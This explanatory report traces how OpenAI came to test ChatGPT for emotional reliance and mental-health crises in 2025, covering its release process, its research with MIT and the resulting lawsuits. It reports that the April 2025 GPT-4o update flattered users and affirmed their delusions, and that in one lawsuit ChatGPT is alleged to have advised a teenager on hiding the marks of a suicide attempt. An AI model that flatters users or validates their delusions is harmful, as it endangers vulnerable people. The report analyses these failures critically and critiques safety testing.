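# How OpenAI came to treat emotional reliance and mental-health crises as safety hazards in 2025

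## What did OpenAI change in October 2025, and what do its terms mean?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. It answers questions, drafts text and writes computer code, and many people also talk to it about their private lives. By late September 2025, more than 700 million people were using it every week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. With that many users, even rare kinds of conversation happen often. Some users are suicidal, some are losing touch with reality, and some have come to prefer the chatbot to other people.

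On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and would continue to do so. Harms that people reported after release, some of them in lawsuits, led the company to expand what it tests before release.

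OpenAI calls this standard set its baseline safety evaluations and publishes the results in a system card, the document that reports a model's safety testing. The first scores on the new tests came out the same day in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the announcement included estimates of how many users show signs of crisis. OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. It extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A new section, "Respect real-world ties", discouraged replies that could isolate users or make them depend on the assistant. That section has "root" authority, meaning that neither users nor developers who build on the model can override it.

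### The words for the users' condition

OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The company distinguishes this from healthy engagement.

OpenAI uses "mental-health emergency" to mean signs of psychosis or mania, a narrower meaning than the term would have in a hospital. The company said it began with these two because they are relatively common emergencies and tend to be very intense. Depression is also common, but OpenAI reasoned that its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form.

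*Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, defines psychosis as a collection of symptoms in which a person has lost some contact with reality. One symptom is delusions, which are false beliefs, such as the belief that people on television are sending you special messages. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis gives a stricter definition, in which a delusion must be unusual, false and fixed, meaning held with complete conviction. Girgis would call an idea held with 99% conviction attenuated rather than delusional. On this view, a person can grow more convinced of a strange idea for a long time before a psychiatrist would diagnose anything, and Girgis fears that a chatbot can speed up this process.

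Mania is a state of extremely high mood and energy. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Bipolar disorder* (2025) lists among its signs a decreased need for sleep, rapid jumps between ideas, inflated self-worth and reckless behaviour. A manic person may also hold fixed grandiose or persecutory beliefs. Mania and psychosis therefore overlap, so it makes some sense for OpenAI to group them.

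Suicidal ideation means thinking about suicide, with or without a plan or intent to act on it. WHO includes "thoughts about dying or suicide" among the symptoms of a depressive episode.

"AI psychosis" is a press label, not a diagnosis. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, complains in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) that any case involving a chatbot now gets the label. He and two colleagues would rather sort cases by the chatbot's role. A catalyst sets off symptoms in someone with no history of them, while an amplifier worsens an illness that a doctor has already documented. A co-author encourages risky actions through a story that develops over time. The chatbot may also be only the object of the delusion, as when someone developing schizophrenia decides that it has supernatural powers. Torous thinks the catalyst role is very rare and hard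 to prove from media reports.

Even psychiatrists use the term "AI psychosis" differently. Girgis includes cases in which a chatbot reinforces suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI counts suicide separately. A larger difference is that OpenAI counts users who show signs of psychosis or mania whether or not ChatGPT contributed to their condition, so its figures don't measure "AI psychosis" by anyone's definition.

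### Hazard and harm

Harm means injury to a person, or damage to their health, relationships or livelihood. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. With ChatGPT, the hazard is the model's behaviour, such as agreeing with a user that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The user's psychosis, which may have begun long before the first conversation, is not a hazard of the system. The new tests likewise score the model's replies, not the user's state. OpenAI's announcement referred to risks and harms but did not use the word "hazard".

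### How a new model reaches ChatGPT's users

OpenAI described its release process in May 2025, after withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably sycophantic, or too ready to flatter users and agree with them. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of data, then shapes its behaviour through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal answers that people or existing models wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

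The reward signals represent different qualities that OpenAI wants in answers: correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec and appeal to users. The relative weights of these signals strongly affect how the finished model behaves. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback in particular sometimes favours the more agreeable answer. That answer can be bad for the user, and for someone slipping into a delusion it may be the worst one.

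Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Each combined smaller changes that the company had often tested individually first. The name stayed the same, so "GPT-4o" refers to several models that did not all behave alike.

A candidate model then goes through several kinds of check. Offline evaluations test it on prepared sets of prompts, without live users, in areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers spend a lot of time talking to the model and judge whether it feels right. Safety evaluations test whether it meets the company's safety bar. For the most advanced models, they include red teaming, in which people inside and outside OpenAI try to make the model misbehave. The last check is a small A/B test, in which some users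 get the new model and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those of people on the old one.

A/B tests also allow online measurement, which estimates how often a behaviour occurs in real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy results from both prepared conversations and online measurement. The prepared conversations are deliberately hard, so the failure rate on them is not the rate that ordinary users experience. Live traffic is realistic, but a small A/B test includes so few conversations about psychosis or suicide that the estimate is very uncertain.

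### Tests that block a launch and tests that only track progress

A blocking test is one a model must pass before release. A tracking test lets the company compare models over time, and a bad result does not by itself delay a release. According to OpenAI, its blocking tests in May 2025 mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. The company also tested how its models answered questions about suicide or health. It used its newer work on hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. Research on emotional reliance existed but was not yet part of the release process.

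A system that looks for malicious users will tend to miss emotional reliance and delusions, because the user is the person at risk and may not be asking for anything forbidden.

In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it had only proxy measurements or testers' impressions to go on. The October decision partly delivers on this by adding the two new subjects to the standard set of tests. On 12 November the company confirmed in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that these tests were now part of its safety review before deployment. But neither document gives a score below which OpenAI would hold a model back. The tests may only inform the people who decide, so "baseline" should not be taken to mean "pass mark".

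### The Preparedness Framework is a separate system

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated to its second version that April, sets firm rules for other dangers. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has three "Tracked Categories" of model ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

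Each category has thresholds. For example, a model reaches "High" in the biological and chemical category if it can give someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The October announcement did not set out a comparable procedure for emotional reliance or mental health.

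OpenAI probably could not have put the new subjects under the Framework as it stands. To become a Tracked Category, a danger must meet five criteria. It must be plausible, measurable and severe, its harm must be immediate or irremediable, and it must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. A chatbot that deepens one man's delusion falls far below the severity threshold. It would also be hard to call "net new", since, as Torous points out, people had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed. OpenAI noted in the Framework that its other safety work deals with many harms below the severe level, and the baseline evaluations belong to that work.

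The two systems also measure different things. Under the Framework, OpenAI tries to find the most a model can do. In a baseline evaluation, it looks at what the model actually replies, and a model can do badly there without being especially capable. OpenAI has kept the two separate since, and the GPT-5.1 card reports them under separate headings. In 2026 OpenAI was still applying the Framework to new models, and in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, then an upcoming model.

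### The three models

Almost every figure that OpenAI published in October compares two of three models, so it helps to know which is which.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. GPT-5 replaced it as the default on 7 August 2025, but OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users five days later. GPT-5 combines a fast model that answers most questions, a slower one that reasons at length before answering, and a router that chooses between them. The fast model, which OpenAI also calls GPT-5 Instant, is the successor to GPT-4o and matters most here.

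On 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5's personality warmer, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question", because users had found the first version too reserved and professional. OpenAI reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. The "previous GPT-5" in the October figures is this warmer version, listed in the system card as gpt-5-aug-15, which differs slightly from the model launched on 7 August.

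The third model is the update of 3 October, gpt-5-oct-3. OpenAI trained it, with guidance from mental-health experts, to recognise signs of distress more accurately, calm conversations down and point people towards real-world help. The router had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to slower reasoning models. OpenAI judged that the updated Instant model handled them equally well, and began sending them there instead because it was faster.

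The October announcement compares the October model with two earlier ones. Clinicians compared its replies with GPT-4o's, while OpenAI's automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The percentage improvement over GPT-4o therefore doesn't directly show how much the model improved on the August version. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and both of these GPT-5 versions from ChatGPT in February 2026.

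OpenAI wrote the new tests after it released the August model. It built them around cases that its existing models were handling badly, then ran them on the August model.

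## What did OpenAI know before August 2025, and why did its launch tests not cover it?

OpenAI staff were arguing about people's attachment to chatbots five years before the company had a launch test for it. The fullest account of those early years is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), for which the two New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously.

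### Replika

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, outside developers could already build products on OpenAI's language model. One was Replika, an app in which users create an AI friend, and its use boomed during the pandemic. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told reporters that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal tendencies.

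Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. A debate followed in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others said adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content".

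Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She was speaking in 2025, when families were already suing OpenAI, and the article does not reproduce the 2020 memos. Still, several people recall the episode as involving two of the dangers OpenAI now tests for, emotional dependence and bad replies to suicidal people. They do not mention psychosis or mania.

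The ban on adult content addressed only part of the concern, because users can grow attached to a chatbot that never writes anything sexual. It also applied only to other companies' products, and by the end of 2022 OpenAI had a chatbot of its own.

The subject came up again in 2023, after Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, the Bing chatbot made threats and told a Times columnist that it loved him. OpenAI's staff discussed this as a problem of "misaligned" models, which might manipulate people. That description fits a hostile chatbot better than one that agrees with its users too much.

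### The GPT-4o system card

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a voice mode for GPT-4o that sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious that the company cut the sound during the livestream. Outside testers with early access began thanking the chatbot, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* discussed emotional attachment to the model in August 2024, three months after the text version had reached ChatGPT. In section 5.1, "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance", the company reported that testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It judged these instances benign but thought they called for research into possible effects over longer periods. OpenAI said that users might come to need less human company, which could help lonely people but damage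 healthy relationships. It also said that the model's memory for personal details could make the product compelling but encourage dependence. The company intended to study the matter further.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI described each risk, then a countermeasure, then a measurement. For example, a voice model might identify a stranger from a recording, so OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse, and the share of correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. It did the same for unfounded guesses about a speaker's character or background, where accuracy rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI described emotional reliance under "Societal Impacts", beside health and scientific research, but gave no countermeasure or score for it.

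OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for not covering emotional reliance in its launch tests. One exchange can show whether a model refuses to identify a voice, whereas attachment develops in the user over weeks. But OpenAI did run experiments on people for the GPT-4o system card. To measure how persuasive the model's voice was, it surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race and asked for their opinions again a week later. Persuasion was then a category in the company's Preparedness Framework, with thresholds fixed in advance, so OpenAI had to measure it before classifying the model, but it had no such requirement for emotional reliance.

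OpenAI later removed persuasion from the Framework as well. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, dates the change to 15 April 2025, ten days before OpenAI completed the GPT-4o update that became notorious for excessive flattery. The persuasion tests dealt with political opinions and would probably not have caught the flattery. But after the change, none of the Framework's categories concerned a model's influence on the person talking to it.

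### What OpenAI found in its users' conversations

OpenAI began the further study it had promised in autumn 2024, with researchers from the MIT Media Lab, and the two groups published it on 21 March 2025. The study had two parts. The first, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined real conversations. The paper uses "affective use" to mean emotional engagement with the chatbot.

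The researchers built 25 automated classifiers. Each is a prompt that asks a language model to answer yes, no or unsure to one question about a piece of conversation, such as whether the assistant used a pet name like "honey". Five classifiers check a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. The other 20 look for specific signs, 12 in the user's messages, six in the assistant's and two in exchanges between them. To save computation, the researchers ran a specific classifier only when a related broad one had detected its theme.

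The method has known weaknesses. Longer conversations give the classifiers more chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers checked the classifiers only against a small set of internal examples, and analysed only conversations in English. OpenAI was looking for attachment, and its five themes did not include delusion, mania or suicide, so even perfect classifiers could not have measured how many users were losing touch with reality.

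The researchers compared two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, the more natural of ChatGPT's two voice features. The "power users" had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the control group was a random sample of its users. Classifiers made about 36 million judgements on more than 3 million conversations. To protect privacy, no human read the conversations. OpenAI's own summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which is easy to mistake for the number of conversations.

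Power users triggered every classifier more often than the control group did, and they triggered some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. But power users differed more from one another than from the control group. Among roughly 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The rate rose steeply within the top tenth and passed 50% for a few people.

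Phang and colleagues also gave both groups a short questionnaire and received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the control group and 1,743 from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be distressed by changes in its voice or personality. Only a minority in either group regarded it as a friend. The sample is hardly representative, because people chose whether to answer and the questionnaire appeared only on the website, although the voice feature had at first been available only on phones. The researchers could compare answers with behaviour for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional signs in their conversations, which is some evidence that the classifiers were detecting something real.

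The researchers also followed power users over time. Emotional use stayed level or declined for most of them but increased for a small group. They could not tell whether the model or something else in those people's lives had caused the increase.

Phang and colleagues warned that effects on a small group may not be noticeable when a company averages or samples across the whole platform. OpenAI's A/B tests combine users' ratings in this way, and a month after publishing the warning, OpenAI relied on such a test to approve an update.

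### The four-week trial

The second part was a randomised trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. They asked participants to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid them $100.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and engaging voice. Participants discussed personal subjects from a daily list ("Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life"), impersonal ones, or whatever they liked.

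Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. The researchers then used regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with each outcome when the others were held fixed, adjusting for people's initial scores, age and gender. The table gives the main coefficients. A positive number means a higher score in week four, which is worse for every outcome except socialising.

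| Outcome (scale) | More daily use | Neutral voice, against text | Engaging voice, against text | Personal topics, against free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | −0.05 | – | 0.03 (uncertain) | – |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

*Regression coefficients from Fang and colleagues. A dash means that they reported no clear effect. The last three columns hold daily use constant.*

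People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and reported more problematic use. Time spent was most strongly linked to dependence. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by total time, the tenth who used ChatGPT most had a statistically significant fall in socialising and a rise in dependence.

Voice mattered less than OpenAI had supposed in 2024. In ordinary use, most classifiers fired between three and ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers assigned the mode at random, the difference was no longer clear, which suggests that people who want emotional conversation choose voice, and that voice does little to make them want it. At equal daily use, people in both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This advantage faded with longer use, and heavy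 users of the neutral voice socialised less than comparable text users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries summarise the result as voice making no difference, which is roughly right for the heaviest users but omits the modest benefits at lower use.

The classifiers also detected more emotional cues from the assistant in text than in either voice version, even the one instructed to be engaging, so the system card's concern about a human-sounding voice had directed attention to the wrong part of the product.

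People given personal prompts were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. A company that looked for unhealthy attachment only in intimate conversations could therefore miss some of it.

### Why heavy use does not prove harm

The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, but participants decided for themselves how long to use the chatbot. The trial's most quoted finding is about length of use, so it is a correlation.

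People who are already isolated may simply talk to a chatbot more. Some of the data support this, since participants who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT for slightly longer (a correlation of −0.09). Adjusting for initial scores handles the simplest case, in which lonely people start lonely and stay so. But if someone's relationship ended in the second week, the breakup could make them both lonelier and more likely to spend time with ChatGPT, and the adjustment wouldn't correct for that.

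Phang and colleagues found that longer use went with a fall in socialising, but the correlation was −0.217, so time spent accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Less sociable people used the chatbot more, yet the least sociable people improved slightly on average. This is probably because of regression to the mean, in which people with extreme scores on a first questionnaire tend to score closer to the average on the next.

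The trial also lacked a group that used no chatbot. Participants were on average a little less lonely after four weeks and also socialised a little less, but lead author Cathy Mengying Fang and her colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain either change. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang cautioned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm. A later survey followed 2,149 adults in four countries for a year, which gives a better idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports it as evidence that chatbot use may increase loneliness as well as result from it, though a survey can't rule out other causes either.

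The trial is equally weak evidence of safety. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes. Some people whose crises the Times later reported talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. The participants were adults paid to do set tasks, which the researchers thought would dampen emotional use. After the first week, the average score for dependence was only 1.45 out of 5. So in March 2025 OpenAI had a plausible warning about heavy users, but almost no data on the kind of use that should have worried it most.

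OpenAI also had no ready-made launch test. Six of the classifiers scored the assistant's messages, and OpenAI could have run those six on a candidate model, but no one knew which cues caused harm. Phang and colleagues listed as an open question whether any measure taken from single conversations could predict long-term effects on users.

### The update of 25 April 2025

While the researchers were publishing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders were receiving emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The senders said it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the new behaviour "on our radar". OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence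 operations and child exploitation material, but it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

OpenAI was also preparing an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's 2 May post-mortem, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

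OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and users' thumbs score the flattering answer one point above the honest one. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer comes out 0.6 points ahead and training favours it. If other signals reduce that share to 40%, the flattering answer comes out 0.2 points ahead, and training favours it even though the primary signal itself hasn't changed.

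A thumbs-up also reflects how someone feels right after reading an answer. In an earlier statement quoted by Georgetown Law, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. ChatGPT's memory may have added to the problem. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

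The candidate then went through OpenAI's usual checks. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company went with the positive results over the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

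OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users quickly began posting examples. Georgetown Law cites one who told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and got the reply "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted that the user was a messenger from God. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

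In the post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that it was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects the user's emotions back, but that this work had not yet "become part of the deployment process". In the next sentence, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the process, but not tests for emotional reliance. The company had also newly promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, so a reviewer could in principle have objected to a model that encouraged dependence, but would have had no test score to support the objection.

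Two other remarks in the post help explain the gap. OpenAI had considered the update fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and it published system cards only for big launches. GPT-4o's personality could therefore change repeatedly with much less public documentation than a new model would get. The company also admitted that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, because a year earlier it had not seen people use ChatGPT for this as much. Given Replika and the system card, this explanation is only half convincing. OpenAI may well have been surprised by how many people used ChatGPT this way, but it had known about this kind of use for years.

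### HH and GG

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers produced many candidates for the April update and narrowed them down to a handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests. In the A/B test, users clearly preferred the answers from a candidate that staff called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and his product team had come to treat the rate at which people returned as an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company pays attention to this rate because it shows that people find ChatGPT useful.

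Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, then did its "vibe check" and reported that HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This doesn't quite match OpenAI's post-mortem, in which the company said that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Perhaps the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but the formal review recorded only a complaint about tone. If the employees are right, though, someone had identified the defect before the launch, and OpenAI's main problem was that its process gave such a judgement little weight against good metrics.

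A test for sycophancy was feasible. In 2021 a researcher described the risk of models that seek approval above all else, and in 2022 Anthropic, a rival company, developed an evaluation for it. OpenAI was already working on its own evaluation, and the episode led it to speed up that work.

OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG. In the post-mortem it described GG's responses as "more balanced", which they no doubt were compared with HH. But Altman had complained on X that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore returned hundreds of millions of people to a model that the chief executive had publicly criticised for the same fault. Many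 of the users who came to harm that spring and summer were talking to GPT-4o in this period, and HH, which was in use for only a few days, can't account for all of the worst cases.

### What the GPT-5 system card left open

OpenAI continued to discuss the subject internally after the rollback. In June, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave staff a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users, and colleagues afterwards told him stories about their own friends and relatives. The next public evidence of progress was the GPT-5 system card of 7 August.

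By August 2025, OpenAI had a test for sycophancy. It said it had changed the system prompt of the GPT-4o version still in service after the April episode, but that system prompts have less effect than further training. For GPT-5, it therefore graded answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward signal in training. On a prepared set of conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main (the fast model that replaced it) scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of gpt-5-main's answers was 69% lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

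The prepared conversations are deliberately hard, so 0.145 is not GPT-4o's everyday rate. Training a model on a grade and then testing it with a similar one also carries some risk, because the model may learn what earns a good grade. The fall measured in live traffic is better evidence that users would notice a change, although OpenAI called that result preliminary.

OpenAI wrote in a paragraph under the heading "Looking ahead" that it was researching emotional dependency and other forms of mental or emotional distress. It said these were especially hard to measure, partly because "while their importance is high, their prevalence currently appears to be low". It was consulting clinicians and specialists in how people interact with computers, and expected to report more soon.

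Rare problems are hard to measure in a small A/B test, but that doesn't justify having no offline test. Testers can write or collect the rare conversations, as OpenAI did for other rare and dangerous subjects in the same card. OpenAI lacked an agreed idea of what counted as a bad answer. Graders can fairly easily recognise a reply that praises a terrible business plan, but it is much harder to say when warmth towards a lonely person becomes encouragement to depend on the chatbot. In August, OpenAI was still asking its outside experts to comment on the definitions.

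## What happened to users, and what do the lawsuits allege?

By November 2025, the reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The first family to sue OpenAI over a death did so in August 2025, and by December 2026 the company faced dozens of lawsuits, including nine from US states.

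These accounts are fairly good evidence of how ChatGPT behaved. They are much weaker evidence of what its behaviour did to people.

### The cases that reporters found

Several of the Times cases involved delusions. ChatGPT told a young mother in Maine that she could communicate with spirits from another dimension. It reinforced a New York accountant's worst suspicions by telling him that he was living in a computer simulation, like the hero of *The Matrix*. It told Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

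In these cases, the chatbot asserted the false belief itself, which goes further than failing to notice that someone was unwell. In Brooks's case, it also suggested what to do next. This is close to what the psychiatrist John Torous calls a co-author. But the reporters give no medical history for any of the three, so their account can't show whether ChatGPT triggered an illness or worsened one that already existed.

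The effects lasted a few hours for some users and weeks or months for others. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in October 2026, describe longer-lasting effects. Hill wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works wanted an authoritative source of information. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation and advocacy group, allege that ChatGPT manipulated both of them over several months until they developed psychosis, and say that both are now recovering. Their recovery is consistent with the conversations having contributed to the illness, but many psychotic episodes end with treatment anyway.

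In August 2025 a former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Lawyers for his estate allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In a separate suit, Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Adams was not the one using ChatGPT, so warnings to users would not have reached her.

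Unhealthy attachment, which OpenAI also added to its tests, appears in these accounts mainly as a step towards worse harm. Lawyers for the first eight plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fostered dependence, but the injuries they name are deaths, delusional disorder and suicidal thoughts. The evidence that emotional reliance does serious harm by itself is therefore more limited than the evidence about delusion and suicide. It may also be harder to collect, since someone who has slowly stopped seeing friends is less likely to be covered by a newspaper or to bring a lawsuit.

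### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with his schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide, and he died on 11 April. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), though a family had brought a similar case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, the year before.

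The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people close to him. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended, and that its final messages included practical instructions. According to Fortune (2025), he asked ChatGPT how to hide the marks after a suicide attempt in March, and it advised him.

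Fortune also reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often, and that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. The sixfold difference is less damning than it looks, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, and ChatGPT's replies tend to be long. The 377 messages are more troubling because, if the figure is right, OpenAI's software could recognise the danger, and the weakness was in what happened next. This doesn't contradict the Times finding that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm, since software can label messages without anyone at the company looking at the labels.

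The Raines' main legal theory is that ChatGPT is a defective product. Under strict product liability, a maker can be responsible for the harm a defective product causes even if it took reasonable care. According to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also allege failure to warn and negligence, which requires a lack of reasonable care.

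Lawyers for the later plaintiffs listed the alleged defects in a petition to the court: memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms that convey empathy, heightened sycophancy, a persistent push for further conversation and round-the-clock availability. Some of these features are what make ChatGPT useful, and it would be odd to call round-the-clock availability a defect. The sycophancy claim is stronger because OpenAI itself had withdrawn an update for being sycophantic.

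That update can't have contributed to Adam's death, because OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025, almost two weeks after he died. In his last weeks he was probably using GG, the late-March version that OpenAI later restored.

On 22 October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards before Adam's death, both times to increase engagement, according to *News Alert* (2025), a one-page summary that promotes the new filing. One alleged change, about two months before the death, took suicide and self-harm off a list in the Model Spec of content the model should not produce, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports. The family's lawyers say this changes the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages, according to Ostrovsky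 (2025) in TIME.

The Model Spec is public, so anyone can check whether its wording changed. OpenAI's motive and the effect on ChatGPT's replies are much harder to establish. GPT-4o flattered users even though the Spec prohibited it, so the Spec's wording doesn't prove how the model behaved.

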